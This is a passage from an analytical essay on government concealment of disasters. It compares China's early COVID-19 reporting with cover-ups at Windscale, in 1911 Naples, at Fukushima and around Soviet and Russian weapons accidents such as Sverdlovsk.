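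By January 5 two more state laboratories and Zhang Yongzhen's team in Shanghai had full sequences. Zhang's team submitted its sequence to GenBank, a public database, where it awaited review. Zhang's center told the commission that the virus was probably contagious through the airways and recommended precautions in public places. On January 8 the *Wall Street Journal* reported the discovery of a new coronavirus, and state media confirmed it the next day but did not release the genome. Zhang's team published its sequence on January 11, and the state laboratories published theirs on January 12.

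The wait delayed Thailand's confirmation of the first known case outside China. By January 9, scientists there had part of the genome of a virus from a sick traveler from Wuhan, but they had nothing to compare it with. Once Zhang published his sequence, they found a perfect match.

Health authorities temporarily shut Zhang's laboratory. The Associated Press dated the closure to January 12 in its 2020 investigation, but to January 6 in a later one, *Toxic*. The January 12 date makes the closure look like punishment for publishing, but January 6 was the day after he warned the commission.

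Commission officials said they had wanted to keep laboratories safe and had given four of them the same task to make sure the results were accurate. The mistake over chlamydia in 2003 shows why they might have been careful. But a sequence is data and cannot infect anyone, so safety does not explain the ban on publishing it. The need for checking is also a weak explanation after January 5, when three state laboratories had their own full sequences. Some scientists told the Associated Press that researchers at the Chinese CDC, which promotes staff for papers in prestigious journals, wanted to publish first. That would explain the length of the delay, but the evidence is interviews, several of them anonymous.

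### What officials said about human transmission

On January 5 Wuhan's health commission announced that it had found "no clear evidence" of transmission between people. Two days earlier, doctors at one of the city's hospitals had identified an infected family of three, none of whom had visited the market. On January 11 the commission repeated its statement and added that investigators had found no new patients since January 3.

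Two teams of experts from Beijing also failed to find clear signs of transmission between people. They looked for severe pneumonia in people who had been to the market, so they missed milder cases and people infected elsewhere. More than half a dozen doctors and nurses fell ill before the second team left. Its leader, Wang Guangfa, called the outbreak "preventable and controllable" in January but wrote in March that he had always suspected it was spreading between people.

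The Thai case, confirmed on January 13, alarmed Beijing. The next day Ma Xiaowei, the head of the National Health Commission, held a confidential teleconference with provincial officials. He called the outbreak the most severe challenge since SARS, according to a memo described in the Associated Press article *China didn't warn public of likely coronavirus pandemic for 6 key days* (2020). The memo described transmission between people as "possible" and included an order for all localities to prepare for a pandemic. On January 15 the commission sent the provinces 63 pages of confidential instructions. The same day, the head of the Chinese CDC's emergency center told state television that the risk of sustained transmission was low. Five days later, on January 20, Zhong Nanshan, a leading epidemiologist, announced on television that the virus spread from person to person.

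The commission acknowledged the teleconference and later published a notice about it that left out key details. The six days of silence are more open to interpretation. The public statements did not flatly contradict the memo, since Wuhan had conceded that limited transmission "cannot be ruled out," and the WHO received the same wording. Ray Yip, who once headed the US CDC's office in China, thought officials were doing the right thing even if they did not say it, and did not consider the delay unreasonable. But patients and travelers could not take precautions against a danger that only officials knew about. Millions of people were setting out for the Lunar New Year, and Wuhan held a banquet for tens of thousands.

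### Wuhan or Beijing?

Local and national officials each held something back, and in some cases it is still unclear who was responsible.

| Action | Who took it | What remains in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering hospitals to keep case reports secret, December 30 | Wuhan's health commission | Whether national rules left the city any choice |
| Punishing eight people for "rumors," January 1 | Wuhan police | How many other doctors it silenced |
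| Banning unauthorized publication, January 3 | National Health Commission | Whether the motive was safety, accuracy or scientific credit |
| Registering no new cases nationally, January 5–17 | Unclear | Whether local officials failed to report or national officials failed to record |
| Preparing for a pandemic without telling the public, January 14–20 | National leadership | What President Xi Jinping had instructed |

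In *China's Public Health Response to the COVID-19 Outbreak*, Huang saw a cover-up like the one in 2003 but thought local leaders had played a larger part this time. Wuhan's mayor, Zhou Xianwang, blamed the national rules, saying he could disclose information only with authorization. Both may be right, since local officials obstructed doctors who tried to report cases and the city did need approval for public statements.

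Infections in a Shenzhen family, hundreds of miles from Wuhan, make it hard to blame only Wuhan's officials. Yuen Kwok-yung, a microbiologist, found on January 12 that six members of the family had the virus. He said he told disease control offices at every level, including Beijing, but the Associated Press found no trace of his report in the Chinese CDC's internal figures. On January 7, Xi had already given the Politburo Standing Committee "requirements" for handling the outbreak, though nobody has published them. By January 14 at the latest, national leaders knew enough to warn the public.

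### China's own account and the missing data

The Chinese government denies that it concealed anything. China's National Health Commission (2025) described the country as "open and transparent" in sharing information since the outbreak began. The commission was answering questions about the government's April 2025 white paper, *Covid-19 Prevention, Control and Origins Tracing* (China's State Council Information Office, 2025), which calls for a thorough investigation of the virus's origins in the United States.

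Parts of this defense are sound. China announced the outbreak on December 31, answered the WHO's first request within two days, and published a full genome less than two weeks later. Michael Ryan, the WHO's head of emergencies, complained in a private meeting that China was giving the minimum international law required. His complaint implies that China was following the letter of the health regulations, whose deadline starts only when a state has finished its assessment.

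The claim of transparency is harder to reconcile with what China has withheld since. After more than three years of work, the WHO's advisory group on the origins of new pathogens reported in its *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (June 2025) that it had not received much of the information it needed to evaluate every hypothesis. According to CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring*, the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that despite repeated requests, China had not provided hundreds of viral sequences from early patients, details of the animals on sale in Wuhan's markets, or information about research and safety conditions at the city's laboratories. Tedros concluded that both an animal source and a laboratory leak remained possible.

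The missing data do not show which explanation is correct. A government might withhold laboratory records to hide an accident, because it resents foreign inspection, or because it does not know what the records would reveal. Some evidence may no longer exist. Officials had the Huanan market disinfected before scientists collected samples, and Gao Fu, then head of the Chinese CDC, complained to an American colleague that the animals were gone.

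### What the delay cost

The epidemic was growing so fast that a few days mattered. The Associated Press estimated that about 600 people caught the virus in the week when the state laboratories had full sequences but had not released them. By January 20, after almost a week of public silence, the total had passed 3,000. These figures don't measure how many infections an earlier warning would have prevented.

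Lai and colleagues estimated in *Nature* in 2020 how many COVID-19 cases China could have prevented by acting sooner. They used data on people's movements to simulate the epidemic in mainland China up to the end of February, then moved China's control measures to earlier dates. Acting a week earlier would have reduced cases by about two-thirds, which matches an estimate the Associated Press cited that April. Acting three weeks earlier would have reduced them by 95 percent.

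The simulation assumes that China would have introduced all its measures sooner, including restricting travel, isolating patients and sharply reducing contact between people, and that they would have worked just as well. A public warning alone would have achieved less. The one-week scenario is still fairly realistic. It would have moved Wuhan's lockdown from January 23 to January 16, two days after Ma's teleconference. The three-week scenario would have required a lockdown around January 2, when officials knew of only a few dozen cases. That was not a plausible choice at the time, so the scenario is more useful as a measure of how fast the virus spread.

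The model also covers only China, and an earlier warning might not have changed much abroad. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response called February 2020 "a lost month" because most governments chose to wait and see even after the WHO had declared an international emergency. Its *Second report on progress* (2021) said that local and national authorities in China could have acted more forcefully in January, and that only a minority of other countries made full use of the information they had.

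### Why the reforms after SARS did not prevent a second delay

China became much better at detecting outbreaks after 2003. Scientists took months to identify the SARS virus but only days to identify the COVID-19 virus. The government also built an internet-based reporting system that let hospitals send suspected cases directly to the Chinese CDC and the health ministry. In principle, reports no longer had to go through the city and provincial officials who had held up the news about SARS.

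In Wuhan those officials got back into the reporting chain. They required hospital staff to consult supervisors before sending information higher, and they set criteria that few patients could meet. To confirm a case, doctors needed a positive test and a sample sequenced by a laboratory in Beijing. On January 9 one hospital entered two cases in the national system and received confirmation, but according to Yang the cases then disappeared. It is unclear who removed them. Gao, whose agency was supposed to receive such reports, had first learned of the outbreak from social media on the evening of December 30.

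Even with perfect data, the Chinese CDC had no authority to warn the public. It raised its emergency level on January 6 and kept this secret even from many of its own staff. The reforms had helped information reach Beijing faster, but officials there still decided when to tell anyone else.

Outside pressure was also weaker than in 2003, when the WHO complained publicly and advised travelers to avoid Guangdong and Hong Kong. In January 2020, WHO leaders praised China in public while complaining in private that they could not get basic data. Recordings obtained by the Associated Press suggest that they hoped praise would bring more information and feared losing the access they had. That fear may have been justified, but the praise made it easier for China to keep withholding data.

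The reforms did little to make honest reporting safer for local officials, and may have made it riskier. In 2003 the government disciplined nearly 1,000 officials over SARS, which gave others a reason to fear being caught in a lie. But it also made local officials sign pledges that held them personally responsible for cases in their areas, so an honest report could end a career too. These measures raised both F, the damage from discovery, and C, the damage from reporting, in the inequality from the first section. Huang warned in 2004 that an official worried about his post "may well choose to lie" in the next outbreak. Yip suggested that officials in Wuhan remembered the firings of 2003 and feared for their jobs.

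## Do democratic governments hide disasters too?

Elected governments have also hidden disasters, or important facts about them. Britain in 1957, Italy in 1911 and Japan in 2011 did so despite having parliaments, opposition parties and independent newspapers.

### Windscale: keeping a report from an ally

The two reactors at Windscale, on the coast of northwest England, made plutonium for British nuclear weapons. On October 10, 1957, eleven days after the explosion at Mayak, the core of one of them caught fire and released radioactive iodine, cesium and strontium. *England's Windscale Reactor Releases Radiation* (Flynn, 2023) reports that officials confiscated milk from 200 square miles of countryside. Local farmers therefore knew that something had contaminated their milk, while nobody had told the farmers around Mayak about the contamination there.

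The secrecy concerned the causes of the fire. The Atomic Energy Authority, which ran the plant, set up an inquiry under Sir William Penney, the director of Britain's atomic weapons research. His committee spent nine days at the site and interviewed 37 people, according to the summary of its *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile on 10 October 1957*. The committee reported to the Authority's chairman on October 26.

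On November 8, Prime Minister Harold Macmillan told the House of Commons that he was anxious to give it "the fullest possible information" (Hansard, 1957). But he published only "a less technical version" of Penney's findings, along with a report on the protection of workers and the public. He also said there was no evidence of significant harm "to any person, animal or property." The National Archives did not open the full report to the public until January 1988, about a year after Macmillan died.

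Macmillan's main motive was probably to protect nuclear cooperation with the United States. Andrew Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* describes a 1946 American law that restricted the sharing of both civilian and military nuclear information. Britain wanted Congress to relax it, and Macmillan had just returned from Washington, where he had repaired relations after the Suez crisis of 1956. He was weighing whether to publish Penney's report, which, according to Daxue Sun, revealed that producing material for a megaton bomb had contributed to the fire. A detailed account of failures at a British bomb plant could have given Congress a reason to keep the restrictions, which it relaxed in 1958.

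Macmillan therefore hid information from a friendly country because he wanted its help and feared Britain would not get it. That kind of fear can discourage a government from reporting just as much as a trade ban can.

He may also have wanted to protect exports. Britain hoped to sell nuclear power stations abroad, and he assured the Commons that the accident had no bearing on the safety of those it was building. Secrecy may also have been a habit, since Wikipedia's *Windscale fire* describes an earlier leak of strontium-90 in 1957 that the government covered up too.

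The opposition did not press Macmillan hard. Hugh Gaitskell, the Labour leader, asked only whether the government would publish the reports of three follow-up committees. His colleague Alfred Robens stressed the value of reactor exports and invited Macmillan to repeat his assurance about the power stations. Another Labour member, Harold Davies, asked for a completely independent committee to investigate any future accident. Macmillan answered that all the real experts worked for the Atomic Energy Authority in one way or another.

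### Naples: hiding an epidemic after openness failed

Italy's government concealed a cholera epidemic in 1911 because the previous government had suffered badly for being open about an outbreak the year before. Cholera appeared in Apulia, in the southeast, in the summer of 1910 and reached Naples by September. Luigi Luzzatti's government first tried harsh measures, which provoked violence. On the advice of health experts, it then gave the public more information and asked for cooperation. It declared the port of Naples contaminated on September 25. *The Anomalous Quarantine Situation In New York Bay* (1912) reports 1,814 cases and 899 deaths in Italy between August 17 and November 1.

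Naples depended on its port, from which thousands of emigrants left for America. *L'épidémie que le monde a oubliée* (Tourangeau, 2021) describes how the city council, the chamber of commerce, employers and workers' associations united against the restrictions. The keepers of emigrants' boarding houses, who had ties to the Camorra, the Neapolitan mafia, joined them. They claimed that the government had invented the epidemic to benefit northern cities, and they threatened an armed revolt. Luzzatti gave way in February 1911. The socialist newspaper *Avanti!* then accused him of surrendering to the Camorra, and his government fell that spring.

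His successor, Giovanni Giolitti, ordered the head of public health to stop the infection at any cost and with the greatest possible secrecy. Officials sealed wells and banned shellfish, but they also falsified statistics, silenced doctors and secretly paid newspapers. The historian Frank Snowden, in *Naples in the Time of Cholera, 1884–1911*, attributes Giolitti's policy to the economic and political damage of 1910. Cholera threatened emigration and exports of wine and olive oil. The government was also celebrating 50 years of Italian unification in 1911, with international exhibitions in Rome and Turin that needed foreign visitors.

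Other governments knew about the cholera. Early in 1911 the US surgeon general, Walter Wyman, publicly advised Americans to consider avoiding southern Italy, based on reports from Henry Geddings, an American health officer in Naples. Italy's ambassador replied that the country was "entirely free from cholera," as Snowden recounts in the chapter *Concealment and crisis* (1995). That summer infected passengers reached New York. *The Cholera Situation* (July 1911), in the US government bulletin Public Health Reports, listed 28 cases there in less than six weeks, most of them found at sea or in quarantine. US officials began testing every steerage passenger from infected ports and recording where Italian arrivals were going.

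Giolitti's government then offered the Americans a deal. According to Tourangeau, US authorities agreed, mainly for economic reasons, to respect the secrecy in return for strong health measures and regular bulletins on the epidemic. The bulletins Italy sent understated the epidemic. The American ambassador in Rome favored the arrangement, but the US public health service objected and kept publishing. In October, Public Health Reports reported that cholera continued in Italy "apparently unabated." Argentina quarantined ships from Italy, and Giolitti responded by banning emigration to Argentina.

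Snowden writes that Italy largely succeeded in hiding the epidemic from its citizens, other countries and historians. The American bulletins suggest that Italy hid the epidemic's scale better than its existence. Italian sources give only 2,000 to 3,000 deaths for 1910 and 1911, while Snowden's estimate for 1911 alone is 14,000 to 16,000. Some estimates for the whole epidemic reach 32,000, but the records are too poor to verify them. Nobody can say how many lives a government warning would have saved.

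The official version, that the 1911 epidemic spared Naples, lasted until the 1990s. Snowden found references to cholera by chance while studying the politics of farm workers. Retreating German soldiers had burned the city's secret archives in the Second World War, so he reconstructed the epidemic mainly from the files of the US public health service.

### Fukushima: a forbidden word and unpublished forecasts

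The earthquake and tsunami of March 11, 2011, disabled the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in northeastern Japan. The public soon knew that the plant was in trouble, but its operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), and the government each withheld facts about how serious the accident was.

| What the company or officials withheld | How long | How it came out |
|---|---|---|
| That reactor fuel had melted | Two months | TEPCO acknowledged it in May 2011 |
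| Forecasts of where fallout would spread | About two weeks | The Nuclear Safety Commission, a government body, released them on March 23, 2011 |
| A worst-case scenario that included evacuating Tokyo | Until early 2012 | Journalists reported it |
| The instruction not to say "meltdown" | Five years | Lawyers appointed by TEPCO reported it in June 2016 |

Sakae Muto, a TEPCO vice president, spoke of a possible meltdown until March 14. At a news conference that day, a colleague brought him a memo from TEPCO's president, Masataka Shimizu, and whispered that the prime minister's office had forbidden the word "meltdown." A camera recorded the scene, according to the South China Morning Post's *Former Japanese official denies pressuring power company not to use the word*. TEPCO then spoke of "core damage," although its officials knew that the fuel had probably melted.

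It is still unclear who instructed Shimizu. The Japan Times (2016) reported that the three lawyers thought it "highly likely" that the government had pressured him. They noted that someone in the government had been unhappy when TEPCO released a photo of a wrecked reactor building on March 12 without telling officials first. But they found no proof of pressure. Fairewinds' *Tepco head apologizes for 3/11 ban issued on 'meltdown'* says they did not interview Naoto Kan, the prime minister in 2011, or Yukio Edano, his chief cabinet secretary, because they had no authority to. Both men denied giving such an order.

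The panel TEPCO appointed might have welcomed evidence that the government shared the blame, and the politicians had reputations to protect. The memo shows what Shimizu told his staff but doesn't establish whether anyone had told him to say it. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the lawyers also found a shared understanding within TEPCO that its staff should avoid acknowledging a meltdown. Naomi Hirose, the company's president by 2016, did not blame the government. "I would say it was a coverup," he told reporters, according to CTV News.

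The fallout forecasts came from a government computer system called SPEEDI. The Japan Times (2012) reported that on March 15 the science minister and senior officials decided to withhold its results, which an internal document said "could by no means be released to the public." That evening a ministry monitoring car measured 330 microsieverts an hour in the town of Namie. Anyone outdoors there would have received the usual annual limit for public exposure, one millisievert, in about three hours. According to the final report of the government's inquiry, published by Japan's Cabinet Secretariat, ministry officials recognized that they might need to explain the danger and consider evacuation, but thought it might be difficult to evaluate the readings on their own.

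Meanwhile, some people stayed in the path of the fallout. Seiki Soramoto, a lawmaker and former nuclear engineer who had advised Kan, told Bellona that the prime minister's office had hidden the forecasts. The internal document suggests that the science ministry was responsible, though both may have played a part. The ministry later accepted some responsibility but argued that it had followed the government's disaster plan, according to *Science ministry admits failings in handling of SPEEDI data*.

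Investigators disagreed about how much the forecasts would have helped. The government's inquiry and a private commission concluded that officials should have used them to plan evacuations. The parliamentary commission (NAIIC 2012) thought they had limited value for that purpose. At least one forecast assumed that the reactors would release all their radioactive material, which did not happen. In 2016 the nuclear regulator decided to rely on radiation measurements rather than forecasts, arguing that uncertain forecasts could cause confusion. The Science Council of Japan objected that many other countries plan to use forecasts. Uncertainty was a reason to explain the forecasts carefully, but it did not justify keeping them secret while people were deciding where to flee.

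Poor records made it harder to establish who was responsible. Quintana (2012) reports that a task force chaired by the prime minister kept no minutes and that officials suppressed the worst-case scenario. They may have done so for fear of causing panic, but the evidence about motive is weaker here than for Macmillan or Giolitti.

### Does democracy prevent concealment?

These cases show that democracy doesn't always prevent concealment. In Naples, political competition even gave the government a reason to conceal, because Giolitti had seen how openness hurt Luzzatti. In the inequality from the first section, C includes what voters, businesses and rival parties may do to a government that reports bad news. Democracy can raise C as well as p, the chance of discovery.

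How much democratic institutions raise the chance of discovery depends on whether anyone outside the government has both the information and a reason to publish it. In 1957 the experts worked for the organization under investigation, and the opposition also wanted to sell reactors. Most Italian newspapers kept quiet in 1911, though the Vatican's *Osservatore Romano* did not. Japanese journalists did much better, publishing the worst-case scenario and the ministry's internal document within about a year. Japan also held several separate inquiries, although the International House of Japan (2026) notes that such bodies usually disband after publishing their findings. Courts played little part in any of the three cases. The lawyers found that TEPCO had broken no law by delaying, and the talk of legal action against the company and the panel came from Edano.

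Exposure also deters leaders less when it comes late. Macmillan died before the full Penney report was released, and Giolitti had been dead for more than 60 years when Snowden's book appeared. Leaders who think only of their own careers will discount any discovery likely to come after they leave office, so a free press that exposes a secret within months deters them much more than an archive that opens after 30 years.

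These cases better fit the weaker claim that democracy shortens or limits concealment. Britain and Japan acknowledged their accidents quickly but hid the causes or severity, while the Soviet Union gave its citizens no explanation of Kyshtym for decades. Italy, which tried to hide a whole epidemic, was less democratic than Britain or Japan, since women and many poorer men could not vote.

But three cases cannot show how often democracies hide disasters, because historians know only about the cases that were exposed. Adding more famous examples, such as the 1968 crash of an American nuclear bomber near Thule in Greenland, would not solve this problem. Some concealments stay hidden in every kind of state, but probably more do where governments never open their archives, so a simple count of known cases would make open countries look worse than they are. A fair comparison has to start with a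 list of events chosen without regard to whether anyone hid them, and then measure how long each government took to report them.

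## How were accidents in secret weapons programs hidden?

Any government, elected or not, has a further reason to stay silent about an accident in a secret weapons program. An honest account may reveal that the program exists, how far it has progressed, or that the government has broken a promise. These revelations add to C, the damage from reporting. Reporting an accident in a secret military AI project could reveal the same things.

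Officials gave a misleading account of each of the four accidents below. One account lasted two days and another more than 28 years.

| Accident | Official story | Whom it misled, and for how long | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nedelin missile explosion, 1960 | A marshal died in an air crash | Soviet citizens, for more than 28 years | A Soviet magazine told the story in 1989 |
| Thule bomber crash, 1968 | Denmark allowed no nuclear weapons in Greenland | Danish voters and most politicians, for 27 years | The Danish government released a secret paper in 1995 |
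| Sverdlovsk anthrax release, 1979 | People ate tainted meat | Soviet citizens and some Western scientists, for 13 years | President Boris Yeltsin admitted the cause in 1992 |
| Nyonoksa explosion, 2019 | A rocket engine exploded and radiation stayed normal | Mainly local people, for two days | Russia's nuclear company admitted that a radioactive source was involved |

### Nedelin: a missile explosion becomes an air crash

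On October 24, 1960, an R-16 intercontinental missile exploded on its launch pad at Baikonur, in Soviet Kazakhstan. Engineers were working around the fueled missile when an electrical fault started its second-stage engine, which burst the stage below. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the head of the missile forces, had been pressing for a launch before November 7, the anniversary of the revolution. He died along with dozens of engineers and soldiers. In 1994, a state commission put the death toll at 78, but another Russian estimate is 126.

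The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, ordered complete secrecy. Two days later, newspapers printed a short communiqué saying that Marshal Nedelin had died in an air crash and naming no other victims, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster*. The disappearance of a marshal needed some explanation, but the other victims were not public figures. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Nedelin Disaster* reports that officials told those victims' families to keep quiet.

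Disclosing the R-16 explosion would have exposed a military weakness. The older Soviet long-range missile, the R-7, used liquid oxygen and could not be kept ready to launch for long. The R-16 was supposed to solve that problem, and Khrushchev was boasting about Soviet missiles at the time. No treaty banned the R-16, so he had no legal reason to hide the explosion.

Foreigners soon heard about the accident anyway. An Italian news agency reported in December 1960 that Nedelin and 100 others had died in a rocket explosion. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the West, also described it, according to a 1965 press clipping in the CIA's *Missile Disaster Told by Spy*. Soviet citizens were therefore kept uninformed the longest, although they could have done the least military harm with the information.

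Officials were more open inside the program than outside it. Leonid Brezhnev, who led the investigation, told the survivors that nobody would stand trial. His commission found that many people on the pad should have been in bunkers. The R-16 flew successfully in February 1961. The engineers could learn from this accident because they had seen it, whereas Chernobyl's operators never heard about the accident at the Leningrad plant.

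### Thule: a secret between allies

The United States did not hide the crash of one of its B-52 bombers near Thule Air Base in Greenland on January 21, 1968, and soon acknowledged that the plane had been carrying nuclear weapons. The crew had abandoned the plane after a cabin fire, and it hit the sea ice with four hydrogen bombs on board. The bombs' conventional explosives went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion.

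This embarrassed Denmark, which governed Greenland and was two days from a general election. Danish policy banned nuclear weapons from the country's territory. The government announced that the ban covered Greenland and its airspace, and that the bomber had headed for Thule only because of the emergency. The plane had been trying to make an emergency landing there, but nuclear-armed American bombers also patrolled the area routinely.

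Denmark had in effect consented to nuclear weapons in Greenland. In 1957 the American ambassador had asked Prime Minister H. C. Hansen whether his government wanted to know if the United States stored them there. Hansen replied in a secret paper that he had no comment. The Americans took this as permission and kept nuclear weapons at Thule from 1958 to 1965. Few Danish politicians knew about the paper.

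Danish workers who had helped clean up the crash site and blamed it for their later illnesses went to court in the United States in the 1980s. They lost, but the case made hundreds of classified documents public. Denmark released Hansen's paper in 1995, after his party had avoided questions about it for almost four decades.

The American government knew the truth throughout and had no reason to correct an ally. The CIA had also kept quiet about Kyshtym. So p in the inequality from the first section should include only discoveries by people willing to speak.

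### Nyonoksa: a story that kept changing

On August 8, 2019, an explosion at a navy test range near Nyonoksa, in northern Russia, killed five specialists. The defense ministry first reported two deaths, blamed a liquid-fueled rocket engine and described radiation as normal. The nearby city of Severodvinsk had already announced a brief rise in radiation, but it deleted the notice. On August 10 Rosatom, the state nuclear company, acknowledged that five people had died and that the accident had involved an "isotope power source." Three days later Russia's weather service reported that radiation in Severodvinsk had peaked at 4 to 16 times its usual level.

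Meanwhile, four Russian radiation monitoring stations stopped sending data to the Vienna organization that watches for nuclear tests, two on August 10 and two on August 13. Their operators mentioned communication problems, and a deputy foreign minister said that Russia shared such data voluntarily. Two of the stations later resumed and began to send the missing readings. The timing looks suspicious, but nobody outside Russia has shown that officials ordered the stations to stop.

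In October an American diplomat told the United Nations that a nuclear reaction had occurred while Russia was recovering a nuclear-powered cruise missile. Russia has not confirmed this. President Vladimir Putin had announced such a missile, the Burevestnik, in 2018, but an honest account of the accident could still have revealed how badly the missile's development was going.

### Sverdlovsk: the right disease and the wrong source

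On April 2, 1979, anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a military microbiology site in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people in the Urals. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, workers had removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent without replacing it, and the machines ran for several hours. Anthrax mostly affects livestock. People rarely catch it by inhaling spores, but the inhaled form is often fatal.

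Posters and newspapers warned residents about uninspected meat and sick animals, which were not the source of the disease. Health workers still treated people for the correct disease, giving antibiotics to patients' households and vaccinating about 80 percent of the 59,000 people they considered eligible.

By the time doctors confirmed anthrax on April 11, at least 21 people had died. Anyone at the compound who knew about the missing filter could have told the doctors what to test for. Victims most often fell ill nine or ten days after exposure, so an immediate warning could have reached many of them while they were still well.

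An émigré newspaper in West Germany reported an accident involving germs in October 1979. The United States asked Moscow for an explanation the following March. Moscow replied that there had been an "ordinary outbreak" caused by meat sold without proper veterinary checks, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1980). A Soviet delegate told the same story at a conference in Geneva but did not dispel the doubts (Bruns, 1980). In April, the British government still found some features of the reports "puzzling" (Hansard, 1980).

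American intelligence agencies did not believe the Soviet story about tainted meat. In a joint report, the Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk*, they concluded that an accident at the military site had caused the outbreak and that the amount of anthrax was too large for peaceful work. The State Department agreed that weapons stocks were involved but saw too little evidence of current production.

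Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist whom the CIA had asked to examine the evidence, was more skeptical. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) recounts that an American professor living in Sverdlovsk had noticed nothing unusual that April. In 1988 Meselson arranged for Soviet health officials to present their case in the United States, and he called the meat story "completely plausible." The next year he told the Senate that the evidence supported it, though he kept asking to investigate on site.

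### Mapping the victims against the wind

Russia let Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues into Sverdlovsk in 1992 and 1993. Local doctors told them that the KGB had confiscated the hospital records. Their 1994 paper, *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, reconstructs the outbreak from a list of 68 dead that the government used to compensate families, notes on 42 autopsies, gravestones, hospital lists and interviews. The team identified 77 patients, 66 of whom had died.

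Investigators knew where 66 patients lived and worked. Nine of them lived and worked outside the affected part of the city, but five of these had attended military reserve classes at Compound 32, an army base next to Compound 19. The classes began on Monday, April 2, so these five probably inhaled the spores in the daytime that week.

The researchers then marked where each patient would have been during the day that week. They assumed that most workers were at work and that pensioners, night workers and people on vacation were at home. Fifty-seven of the 66 patients' locations fell inside a narrow strip about four kilometers long, from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Three more patients worked elsewhere but lived inside the strip.

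Weather records from the city's airport helped date the release. Between the start of the reserve classes and the first known illness on April 4, the wind blew along the strip only on April 2, from 4 a.m. to 7 p.m. It seldom blew that way during the rest of the month. Livestock had also died of anthrax in six villages farther along the same line, up to 50 kilometers from the compound. Tainted meat would not explain why the cases lay along the wind's path, and the autopsies showed that the victims had inhaled the bacteria.

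Valentin Yevstigneyev, a Russian general, still objected in 1998 that people had fallen ill 50 kilometers away while nobody on the base had. But the list of the dead included five residents of Compound 19, and the known victims in the distant village were sheep and a cow. Meselson and colleagues had also calculated why cases might not cluster near the source. Between 0.3 and 3 kilometers downwind, the dose at the center of the cloud fell by a factor of 40, but the total dose across the cloud's width fell only by a factor of four because the cloud widened.

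The study could not establish what work was being done at the compound. It estimated that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of anthrax was released, whereas the US Defense Intelligence Agency had estimated up to 10 kilograms. A leak as small as the study's estimate could have come from permitted defensive research. The map therefore established where the anthrax came from, but proof of an illegal program had to come from insiders.

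### How the cover stories worked

A good cover story needs an ordinary cause. Anthrax had been present in the Sverdlovsk region since before 1917, and veterinarians reported dead animals before doctors reported dead people. Soviet officials could therefore easily blame the animals for the human cases, although the same cloud had infected both. In Denmark, the emergency landing was also a true detail used to support a false general claim.

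Compartmentalizing information also helped hide accidents, because officials who knew only part of the truth could sincerely repeat a false story. Yeltsin, the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, later said that the official explanation had blamed a dog for carrying the disease. Even Gorbachev received a misleading account of the germ program in May 1990, according to *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010). But compartmentalization also endangers people who need the facts. Doctors who treated casualties from Nyonoksa told journalists that nobody had warned them about radioactive contamination.

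Officials had less reliable control over the bodies and records of the dead. In Sverdlovsk, they buried victims in a single section of a cemetery, in coffins with chlorinated lime. This may have been an ordinary precaution, and it later helped investigators match 61 grave markers to names on the official list. The pathologists' notes and tissue samples also survived.

The Soviet government also attacked those who asked questions. In March 1980, it replied to Washington by accusing the Americans of inventing a pretext to undermine disarmament. Four days later, the state news agency, Tass, published an article called "A Germ of Lying." The Americans damaged their own credibility by accusing Soviet allies of attacking people in Southeast Asia with a toxin called "yellow rain," a charge that investigators later found unsubstantiated. Wampler and Blanton think the charge probably strengthened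 Meselson's doubts about the American account of Sverdlovsk.

### When a treaty makes honesty more expensive

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons. The Soviet Union joined it and declared in 1975 that it had none of the forbidden agents or weapons. But Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of the Soviet program who defected, said that Compound 19 produced anthrax on an "industrial" scale. An honest explanation of the accident would have confirmed that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty and that its declaration was false.

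Internal memos that Hoffman published show how earlier denials made it harder for Soviet officials to be honest about the Sverdlovsk accident. In January 1990 the foreign ministry proposed telling the West that the accident was under investigation and exchanging some information. Defense Minister Dmitri Yazov replied that there had been no accident, and that an exchange would contradict the Soviet claim never to have had biological weapons. The foreign ministry withdrew the wording the next day.

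The timing also suggests that the treaty mattered. In 1989 the Soviet press disclosed the Nedelin explosion in April and the Kyshtym accident in June. In October Vladimir Pasechnik, a leading scientist in the germ program, defected to Britain, so officials had reason to expect that Western governments already knew much of the secret. Officials still decided in December to keep the meat story, and the wish to keep the program secret does not explain that decision well on its own.

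This makes Sverdlovsk the best evidence among these cases that legal exposure encourages concealment. But the germ program was still running, while the other two accidents were about three decades old, so officials may have wanted to protect the program as much as to avoid admitting a breach.

Article V of the treaty also gave other states grounds to ask questions, because it provides for consultation about problems with carrying the treaty out. Later conferences worked out procedures for requesting clarification. The Trench's *Treaties are like roses* (2022) explains that these requests go to the treaty's three depositaries, which are Britain, the United States and Russia, as the Soviet Union's successor. A state that suspected Russia would therefore send its request partly to Russia.

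Questions under the treaty did bring out some facts. The American inquiry in 1980, timed for the treaty's first review conference, led Moscow to confirm an anthrax outbreak. After the 1986 conference agreed on data exchanges, the Soviet Union listed a military research facility in Sverdlovsk. The State Department's *Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* (1988) told the embassy in Moscow to ask whether the facility was in or near Compound 19. In May 1990 Britain and the United States protested jointly, using what Pasechnik had told them, and in January 1991 their experts first visited the Soviet facilities.

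None of this forced the Soviet Union to confess. The convention had no inspectors, and states that wanted stronger checks failed to get them in 1980. Yeltsin made the admission, and he led a new state and could blame the old one. Once the Soviet Union had broken the convention, telling the truth would do it more harm, but the convention made discovery more likely only slowly.

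## What predicts whether a government reports on time?

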